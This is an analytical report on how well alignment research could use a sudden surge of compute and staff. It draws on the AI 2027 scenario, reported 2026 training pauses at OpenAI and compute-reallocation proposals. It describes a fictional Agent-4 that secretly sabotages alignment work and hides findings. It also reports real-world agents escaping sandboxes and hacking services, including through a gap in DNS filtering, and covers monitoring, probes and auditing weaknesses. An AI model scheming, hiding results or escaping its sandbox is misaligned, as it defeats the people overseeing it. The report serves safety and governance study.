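# Readiness of alignment research to absorb a sudden surge of resources

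## The question, and how AI 2027 poses it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Inside an AI company, it competes for staff and chips with the company's products and with capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able. If a company paused its capability research, or a government ordered a pause, much of that research's staff and chips could move to alignment within weeks. The question of readiness is what alignment researchers could do right away if their resources multiplied overnight.

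The answer depends on the kind of work. A team with a finished test and a queue of models to run it on mostly needs chips, but a thousand more chips wouldn't help a team that is still arguing about what would count as evidence of deception, because it has nothing to run yet.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Compute is computing power, counted in chip-hours or as a share of a company's total. A pause stops the advance of frontier capabilities for a time, while a slowdown reduces its rate. In this report, a surge is a several-fold increase, within weeks or months, in the compute, staff, money or model access available to alignment research. Absorbing a surge means turning it into results that the field would not otherwise have produced, so spending a budget is not enough to count as absorbing it.

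An AI system is scheming when it deliberately hides aims its developers would reject, including by behaving well when tested. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading it helps to catch a schemer only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows the reasoning that drives the answer.

### The slowdown ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a surge month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, the company keeps racing and humans lose control, while in the other it slows down and rebuilds its models.

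By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 secretly plans to make the next model loyal to itself, and it holds back the small part of alignment research that might expose it. Its predecessor, Agent-3, notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though the noise had disrupted sabotage. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, also detect thoughts of deception and takeover that the task gives no reason for. The alignment researchers write a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, a joint committee of company and government votes 6–4 to slow down.

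The earliest steps need hardly any new resources. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had used to coordinate, so the copies must now write to one another in English. Weaker models read all of this traffic and look for past lies, which OpenBrain uses to train a lie detector. The company had lie detectors before, but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms.

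At the time of the vote, about ten researchers inside the secured project have at least a year of experience aligning superhuman AI. OpenBrain then quickly vets and brings in several dozen outsiders, which multiplies that expertise by five. The enlarged team questions frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, each in isolation, and the copies contradict one another. The team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does) and has been hiding the solution. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

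With its new staff, the team can explore dozens of research agendas in parallel, of which faithful chain of thought gets the most resources. Agent-4 reasoned in strings of numbers that no human could follow. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to think in English, and its trainers avoid rewarding thoughts that merely look good. According to a footnote, the company enlisted Agent-4 itself to help train Safer-1, because humans could no longer keep up unaided. Three successors to Safer-1 follow within about half a year of the vote.

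| Model | Date in the story | Alignment | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October–November 2027 | Misaligned, but humans can read its reasoning | Speeds up AI research 20-fold (Agent-4: 70-fold) |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Aligned, with readable reasoning | About level with Agent-4 in October |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Not fully readable; researchers accept a written case for its safety | Speeds up AI research 200-fold |
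| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Researchers disagree on whether it is aligned | Far beyond the best humans in every field |

The benefit of the surge comes in the step from Safer-1 to Safer-2. Hundreds of alignment researchers join during December and use Safer-1 as a testbed. They change the training environment, train a model in it, read its chain of thought, compare their findings with the document describing how the model should behave, and then change the environment again. This loop produces many misaligned models before it produces an aligned one.

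Compute grows as well. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 also mentions spending 40% of the compute budget on alignment training instead of 1%, but only in an appendix, as an example in an incomplete list of techniques that OpenBrain might use. The narrative never reports it as an event. If both changes happened together, and the compute budget grew in proportion to OpenBrain's holdings, compute for alignment training would rise about a hundredfold (40 times the share of 2.5 times the total).

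Even with the added humans, the same appendix has AIs doing all of the coding and most of the intellectual labour. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to complete the same programme without AI help. Humans still read and argue about the experiment reports and the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) because they do not fully trust the AIs. By Safer-4, this human oversight has weakened, and the AIs have written most of the tests and most of the safety case. Some of the researchers beg for more time but do not get it because a Chinese rival is close behind.

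Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend any of this as a plan, and they say the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In the AI 2040 plan, which Axios previewed in *First look* (2026), Larsen has since argued for spreading development over many years, perhaps a decade.

### What OpenBrain has ready

The ending works because a good deal is in place on the day of the vote.

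The methods exist in outline. Besides readable reasoning, the appendix lists limits on what a model knows about its own situation during training, debate between AI systems, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and model organisms (models that researchers misalign on purpose to study them). All of these had a literature before the scenario appeared. *AI 2027* says that near-superhuman models will probably need something stronger than leaving the chain of thought alone, and that researchers will presumably have developed or at least explored it by 2027. In the scenario, Agent-4 has also already done the hard part of interpretability, and people only have to retrace it. A real company could not count on that help. It also could not count on readable reasoning, the central method, if the most capable models turn out not to reason in text at all, as the LessWrong post *OpenBrain's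 alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* predicts.

OpenBrain also has AI workers. When it stops trusting Agent-4, it can fall back on Agent-3, which is already a strong researcher and, though also misaligned, is not plotting against anyone. Real companies have moved some way towards this. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But its agents needed much more help than OpenBrain's do. They did very little of the high-level planning, and humans had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed in the preceding six months.

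The experiments give answers in weeks. Roughly two months separate Safer-1 from Safer-2, so if one round of the loop takes a week, the team gets eight or nine rounds. More chips let the team try more training environments in each round, but the ninth round still can't start until the eighth ends. If a round takes a month, the team gets only two, and more chips can't make up the difference. The answers must also be right, which here means the chain of thought has to show the model's actual goals.

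AI 2027 also assumes that outside researchers can get access quickly, which is easier to miss. Earlier in the story, the government requires security clearances for the project, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff for sympathy with AI safety. Five months later, OpenBrain vets several dozen outside alignment researchers within weeks and gives them free access to its most secret model. AI 2027 doesn't explain how the vetting became so quick.

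DeepCent, the Chinese rival, serves as a rough control case in the scenario. It suspects that its own model is misaligned, and, like OpenBrain, it can find experts who claim to have a solution. There are hundreds of them on each side of the Pacific. DeepCent has little time, less expertise than OpenBrain had before the vote, and no good way to tell which proposals work. It picks a strategy that seems workable to everyone in the room, and its next model turns out to be completely misaligned. AI 2027 attributes the abundance of confident experts to the state of the field, which has no agreed practices and no consensus on what is safe.

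### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

OpenAI faced a small version of this situation in the summer of 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

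OpenAI halted only some of its work after the incident. It immediately stopped any frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold on 18 August and still on hold three days later, according to Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued.

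OpenAI has described using the time mostly for security engineering. Its staff put stronger isolation around workloads that run code written by models, cut the riskier ones off from the internet and tested the new barriers with simulated attacks. Before July, monitoring had concentrated on the runs the company considered most dangerous. Afterwards it covered all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models above a set level of capability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the monitored inference, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. Heath pointed out that this is less than 20% of all the company's inference.

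Much less is public about the chips. Heath (2026) interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for TIME in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In a passage reprinted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said, "We've shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research," and went on to mention the monitoring systems. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, summarising the same interview, adds that researchers moved too. Neither Altman's remark nor the company's statement specifies how much compute was shifted. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It later published a chart of what followed, which The Next Web interpreted as showing that the compute "moved rather than stopped". That fits Altman's account but does not show how much of the compute reached alignment research. The August statement lists alignment techniques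 that OpenAI now applies at more stages of training and promises to share more research later, but it does not identify any findings that the extra compute produced.

It also reports, however, that on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until engineers could move them into the new secure environments. Safety and alignment workloads were first in the queue, so some alignment work was apparently waiting too. A halt can free chips while keeping researchers away from the model they want to study. The window was also short, since OpenAI began rolling Astra out in early September (Fortune, 2026).

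On 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to stay, despite the new safeguards. According to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, the agent was working on an information-search task when it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The monitoring worked, but the isolation failed, and so did the training, which already penalized the model for escapes of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, also judged the upgrades insufficient. OpenAI abandoned the run, planned a new one with more alignment measures, and stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months.

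More such halts are likely. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. Companies can reassign staff as abruptly as chips. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But 北京商报 reported that after Anthropic's own models escaped their sandboxes, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams.

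### Four questions for each kind of research

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's surge of resources goes into research and produces an aligned model in about three months. The publicly visible part of OpenAI's surge went largely into engineering, where the staff knew what they wanted to build before they began. Alignment research includes both kinds of work and much in between, and the same four questions apply to all of it.

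- Which input can it use? Compute, people, money, model access and AI labour are poor substitutes for one another. Product engineers can harden a sandbox the week they arrive, but they may have little to offer a theorist.
- How soon can it use that input? OpenBrain's outsiders are at work within weeks. Real newcomers may need clearances, training, or software that nobody has written yet.
- Where does extra input stop helping? Some research consists of steps that must wait for earlier steps, and some depends on a handful of people whose judgement the rest of the project needs.
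- How would anyone know that the results are right? OpenAI found out about its sandbox because an agent got through it. A training method that taught a model to hide its aims would give no such signal, and the researchers around Safer-4 have to decide whether to trust it using tests that AIs mostly wrote.

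## How much computing power safety research has and could be given

Compute is probably the quickest resource to reassign, because the same chips can often serve customers, train a model or run a safety experiment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased or dedicated hardware may not suit its needs if they change. The size of a surge depends on how much compute safety research gets today and how much more a company or government is willing to give it.

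### What safety research gets now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) compute that went to safety research. According to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that share was 6% between 13 and 20 July. It was 12% in the R&D that Anthropic's model Claude led, so safety compute goes disproportionately to work that an AI mostly carries out.

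Anthropic sorted its workloads with a classifier, so the 6% figure depends on what that classifier counts as safety. 박정환 explains that an outsider checking the figure would need Anthropic's category definitions and would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of workloads. The figure also depends on the week chosen, because one large training run between 13 and 20 July would have lowered the safety share even if safety researchers had kept all their chips.

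IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety's share of compute does not measure the company's whole effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. If that is right, some safety researchers already have enough chips, and more would help them little.

OpenAI's roughly 20%, by contrast, is the compute used for monitoring relative to the compute used for the monitored inference. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will cover the cost itself rather than bill customers. If the monitored inference took a tenth of a company's compute, the monitors would take another 2%.

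Monitoring takes computing power for as long as the models run, and the amount grows with traffic. The alarms may give researchers cases to study, but monitoring twice as many runs takes twice the compute and need not answer any new question. During a halt there are fewer runs to monitor, so monitoring compute can fall while research compute rises. A company that counted both as "safety" could report a large increase in safety compute without running any more experiments.

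### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for superalignment, meaning the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. That amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company adds chips. If the total doubles every six months, the promised amount falls to 5% of it after one year and 1.25% after two.

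The team apparently did not get even that much. Jan Leike, who co-led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it the promised 20%. The pledge specified no yearly amount, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

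### Proposals for a larger share

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to make such a promise verifiable by an auditor. They differ greatly in how much of the compute would reach safety research.

The simplest pause would give safety research no compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, describes a temporary pause in which companies must use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave any excess idle. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety research, but expects it to be hard to distinguish from capability research.

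It also proposes a longer-lasting rule that would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start much lower, at perhaps 5%, so that little harm would follow if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. This gradual increase would give alignment researchers time to prepare.

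Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a more detailed scheme in November. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the disclosures, and would then shift compute away from capability work. Their example looks like this, in percentages of all compute:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64 | 19 |
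| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer traffic | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Capability work's total share falls from 66% to 20%. Of those 46 percentage points, 32 go to customers and seven to the research category that includes safety. The example is only an illustration, but a company that stops training still has customers waiting for chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. They think a year's delay would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

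The LessWrong writer ptd (2026) makes a more modest demand in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would score about 210, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power plants, which often spend at least 20–30% of their capital costs on safety. But spending to make a plant safe to run is closer to monitoring than to research, so the analogy is of little use for judging how much research is enough.

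The figure of 205 comes from comparing the worst AI attack so far with Chernobyl. ptd estimates the damage at $3–6 billion for the attack and $700 billion for Chernobyl, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points of ECI. The 36 points between 169 and 205 are about seven doublings, or a factor of nearly 150, which would raise the attack's damage to roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes Chernobyl's. ptd says the assumption is heavily simplified and the demand is too small, but hopes that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent. However, the extra compute might arrive only five points, or one doubling, before AI outperforms the top experts.

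Earlier calls were about overall budgets rather than computing power specifically. Bengio and co-authors, whom Gan cites, argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use.

### How many times more compute that would be

If the percentages were shares of the same unchanged total, a rise from 6% to 25% would mean a little over four times the compute, and a rise to 40% almost seven times. But Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute, while the AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute.

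Larsen and Dean's example can serve to convert one into the other. R&D of both kinds takes 68% of all compute before the shift, and 6% of that is about 4% of the whole. (Their own 4% for research with little effect on capabilities is 5.9% of R&D, almost the same as Anthropic's figure.) After the shift, R&D has shrunk to 30% of all compute. Safety research would then get the following multiples of its present compute:

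| What the new share is a share of | Share of 25% | Share of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute, with R&D still at 68% of the total | 4.2 times | 6.7 times |
| R&D compute, with R&D cut to 30% of the total | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| All compute | 6.1 times | 9.8 times |

The middle row shows a problem for anyone planning a pause. If a company cuts capability research and uses the chips to serve customers, the safety share of R&D can quadruple while safety researchers get less than twice the compute. A pledge should therefore specify the total that the safety share is measured against or, better, an amount in chip-hours.

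These multiples are also far below the 40-fold rise in the appendix to AI 2027, which starts from 1%. If safety research starts at 6%, giving it the entire R&D budget would provide only 17 times what it has now.

Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If the amount of compute grew at the same rate, a safety team with a constant 6% share of R&D compute would have four times as much within a year. Raising the team's share from 6% to 25% of an unchanged total would bring roughly the same increase in weeks, but getting it sooner would help only if the team had experiments ready to run.

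### Who should give up the compute

Chips for safety research have to be taken from other uses. In a 2026 paper, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether they should come from serving customers or from capability research. He models a single company from the point when AI fully automates coding to the point when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed.

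The company divides its compute between capability research (share x), safety research (s) and customers (i). At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. A regulator tries to minimize the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability milestone may slip by more than 12 months, because a rival could otherwise overtake the company.

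More compute speeds up capability research, but only with the square root of the amount. Since the company's total compute keeps growing, halving the research share delays the end of the period by just 4.1 months. Safety research, meanwhile, adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the risk in every later month:

monthly risk = (h + k × pace of capability progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from each month that models of a given ability are in use, and k is the risk from each step up in ability. A slower pace adds months of exposure to h but also gives S more time to grow before the dangerous models arrive. Every 0.69 added to S halves all later risk.

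If the regulator wants slightly more compute for safety, it can take it from customers or from capability research. If it takes the compute from customers, they get less service immediately, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, safety researchers gain time as well as chips, which removes 25% more risk in Gan's baseline. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release once it finishes.

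The better choice therefore depends on how much of the compute could serve customers after the period ends. Gan's threshold is 63.5%. If customers could use all the released chips, their share would jump to 95%. Finishing on time would then be valuable, and the extra safety compute should come from customers. If they could use none of the released chips, their share would stay at 45%, delay would do little harm, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. Taking compute from customers reduces cumulative risk by 0.084 per unit of services they lose. Taking it from capability research reduces risk by 0.062 per unit if customers can use all the released chips and by 0.111 if they can use none.

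Two further results suggest that capability research is the better source for a real surge. First, the threshold rises with the sacrifice the regulator allows, and passes 100% when customers may lose 34.5% of their services. Capability research is then the better source however many of the released chips customers could use. Second, even if customers could use every released chip, capability research is the better source when research at full speed takes more than about 64% of compute. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, though this presumably includes safety research and internal use.

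The headline figures assume that the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers and that the company gives safety the most compute early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the extra compute lowers it to 51%. If it is 25%, the extra compute lowers it to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

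The falls in the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% are the same result at two scales, because Gan assumes the same proportional benefit from safety research in both cases. The probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the risk added up over the whole period. H roughly halves each time, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

The evidence for that benefit is weak. The AI Futures Project wrote, "for the sake of example", that strict regulation built on safety cases might reduce the chance of takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would also reduce it to 40%, with safety research keeping its usual 5% share. His companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), labels this a modelling assumption, and Gan acknowledges that the choice makes safety research productive. In the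 fitted model, each month of safety research at the 5% share lowers all later risk by about 8%, a rate that nobody has observed in a laboratory.

Gan also has to assume how learning responds to compute:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning needs no compute of its own and might come, for instance, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the company holds its shares constant, the largest safety share that customers can fund within their limit is 14.8%, which nearly triples the compute but speeds up learning by only 36%. A share of 25% would speed learning up by 62%, and a share of 40% by 91%. If learning were instead proportional to compute, a share of 40% would make it eight times as fast, and if learning needed no compute at all, the extra chips would not speed it up. The 51% and the 14% could therefore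 be much higher or lower.

The model also leaves out readiness. Extra compute speeds up learning in the same month, without anyone having to hire staff, write software or work out what to test. In the baseline, old knowledge protects against stronger models as well as it did against weaker ones. Under these conditions, spending early looks attractive because knowledge gained early protects for longer. A field that needed six months to prepare would miss the first third of an 18-month takeoff, when Gan's regulator most wants to spend.

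### What counts as safety research

Gan finds that little is lost by committing to fixed shares in advance, even before anyone knows how productive safety research is, unless that research also makes models more capable. This overlap is common in practice. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. Its plan sets aside 25% of compute for safety and leaves 5% for capability research. In its forecasts, it assumes that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used directly for capability research, which would double the effective capability share.

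Larsen and Dean count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply a workable definition, and that restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, even when companies relabel their work to escape the restriction. Calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and outsiders keep their access to the models.

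Where a case is unclear, Westover and Sheffield would rather label harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it could deny computing power to some of the alignment research that would benefit most from a surge. In AI 2027, for example, the retraining loop that produces Safer-2 also makes it more capable than Safer-1, so an auditor following this rule could well classify the whole programme as capability research. Work that uses very little compute would avoid this problem, since Westover and Sheffield think its classification hardly matters.

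The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by requiring publication. A company could use its safety allocation for capability experiments, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published its code and results.

The drawback is that companies might keep their production code and newest algorithms out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code from disclosure in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case, and the auditors, who would have full access to the records, would make sure that any capability progress was still disclosed. Under an alternative that the group considers competitive,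 auditors would themselves judge whether work is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the safety minimum accordingly.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Verifying it still takes a good deal of preparation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere.

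On the website of the November scheme, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this might work:

1. The company logs every workload with its owner, type of chip and chip-hours, along with the code and datasets for R&D jobs.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the company converts different chips into a common unit.
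3. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would catch large abuses more reliably than small ones. With 30 independent draws, a project that used 10% of the non-capability compute would turn up about 96% of the time, but one that used 1% only about 26%. A company could exploit this by splitting a disguised capability programme into many small jobs.

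Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry particularly about compute outside the company and about mislabelled capability work, which they note can occur without deliberate deception. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, the error would still exceed the 4% that non-capability research receives at the start of their example.

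## How research output responds to a sudden increase in resources

A safety team with four times as many chips will rarely produce four times as much research. Gan assumed that half of safety learning grows with the square root of compute. Economists call this kind of rule, which gives the expected output for any combination of inputs, a production function. The main inputs to research are compute and the labour of people or AI systems.

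### Labour and compute

Suppose a team has ten researchers, each of whom can plan and interpret one experiment a week, and enough chips to run ten experiments a week. Getting ten times the chips without new staff, or ten times the staff without new chips, would leave the team still running ten experiments a week. In the first case the extra chips would go unused, and in the second, 90 researchers would be waiting for chips in any given week.

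Labour and compute are complements when more of one does little good without more of the other. They are substitutes when one can largely stand in for the other. Most research is less rigid than the example, because a researcher who is short of chips can think harder about which experiment to run, and one who is short of time can run twenty variants instead of working out which is best. A common formula lets the ease of substitution vary:

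output = (½ × L^r + ½ × C^r)^(1/r), with σ = 1/(1 − r)

L and C are labour and compute as multiples of what the team has now, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply a function of this family to AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Labour and compute count as complements if σ is below 1 and as substitutes if it is above 1. With equal weights, which are only an illustration, output grows by these multiples:

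| σ | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | 10 times the compute and the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 10 |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited compute would only double the output. If it is 2, chips alone go a long way.

Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to data on four leading AI companies. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in the first version and as complements in the second, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. There is even less data on alignment research, and σ surely differs between a team that trains models and one that proves theorems.

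*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a σ of 1 between scientists and compute, but notes that if scientists are harder to replace than that, the best investment plan may put more money into scientists. The same applies to a surge, so a company that moves chips to alignment research without moving people is relying on a high σ, meaning that compute can easily replace scientists.

AI systems can supply some of the missing labour, but a pause limits how much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI more efficient lets it do more of the tasks it can already do with the same chips, while making it more capable also lets it take over tasks from humans. During a pause, a company could run far more copies of its existing models, but those models could take over further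 tasks only if staff got more out of them with better tools and instructions. Because the tasks are complements, those left to humans would limit total research output. The model omits the compute needed for experiments, which the paper acknowledges could also be a bottleneck.

### Many researchers at once

Even with inputs in perfect balance, ten times the effort may bring less than ten times the progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard equation for this:

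growth rate of knowledge = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is total research effort, A is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. A positive β means that progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Economists usually set λ, the exponent on S, below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, as when two teams race to the same result or a hundred teams start with the same obvious idea. Ten times the effort makes progress 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and 5.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75.

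This penalty adds to any loss from an imbalance between inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates S by combining thinking with physical labour and equipment, using a σ of 1. If thinking had a weight of 0.5 and λ were also 0.5, ten times the thinking would raise the pace of progress only 1.8-fold (10 to the power 0.25).

How much work researchers duplicate depends partly on how someone organises it. Five hundred engineers who each take the next test from a shared list will hardly overlap, whereas five hundred newcomers who are each told to find a promising approach to alignment will probably read the same papers and have many of the same ideas. Copies of a single AI model could duplicate even more work, since they start from identical training. Some duplication is still useful, because when nobody can check a safety result directly, a second team that reaches it independently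 adds confidence.

### Steps that have to wait

Some research can't go faster because each step needs the result of the one before. This is serial work. Parallel work consists of steps that separate people, machines or AI systems can do at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part of a calculation limits what extra processors can achieve. His argument leads to this formula, which works for teams as well:

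speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel and n is the factor by which the number of workers grows. With ten times the workers, a project that is 70% parallel takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes about 2.7 times as fast. If 90% is parallel, it goes about 5.3 times as fast.

| Parallel share | 2 times the workers | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
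|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

The shares are illustrative. Nobody has measured p for alignment research. (The 50% row gives the same 1.8 and 2.0 as a σ of 0.5 did, and this is no accident: Amdahl's formula is the production function above with a σ of 0.5 and with parallel and serial work as the two inputs.)

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, thinks the serial part matters most. In *a note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces that different people can do at once. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, and nobody can finish any of them faster.

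By Amdahl's formula, a project that is 90% parallel looks well suited to a surge. In Soares's example, the benefit of a surge also depends on how large the field already is. Twenty people would need 50 years to finish. Two hundred would need 25, because the serial pieces take that long, and two thousand would also need 25.

Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who justify advancing capabilities by saying that their work helps alignment more. If human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the serial work, even if the field gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in return. His argument also supports a pause over a surge alone, because a pause adds calendar time and a surge adds only labour.

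Soares thinks the most parallel work would be many people studying an AI's thinking with good tools for seeing inside it. Observing how current models behave also tends to be parallel. He puts the theory of minds and the search for the right concepts at the serial end, and expects to need a lot of both. As historical evidence, he cites Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, each of which took someone years of rebuilding concepts. He adds that fields often advance by building on subtly bad ideas until a new generation knows enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, he argues, they won't happen within five years, however many people join.

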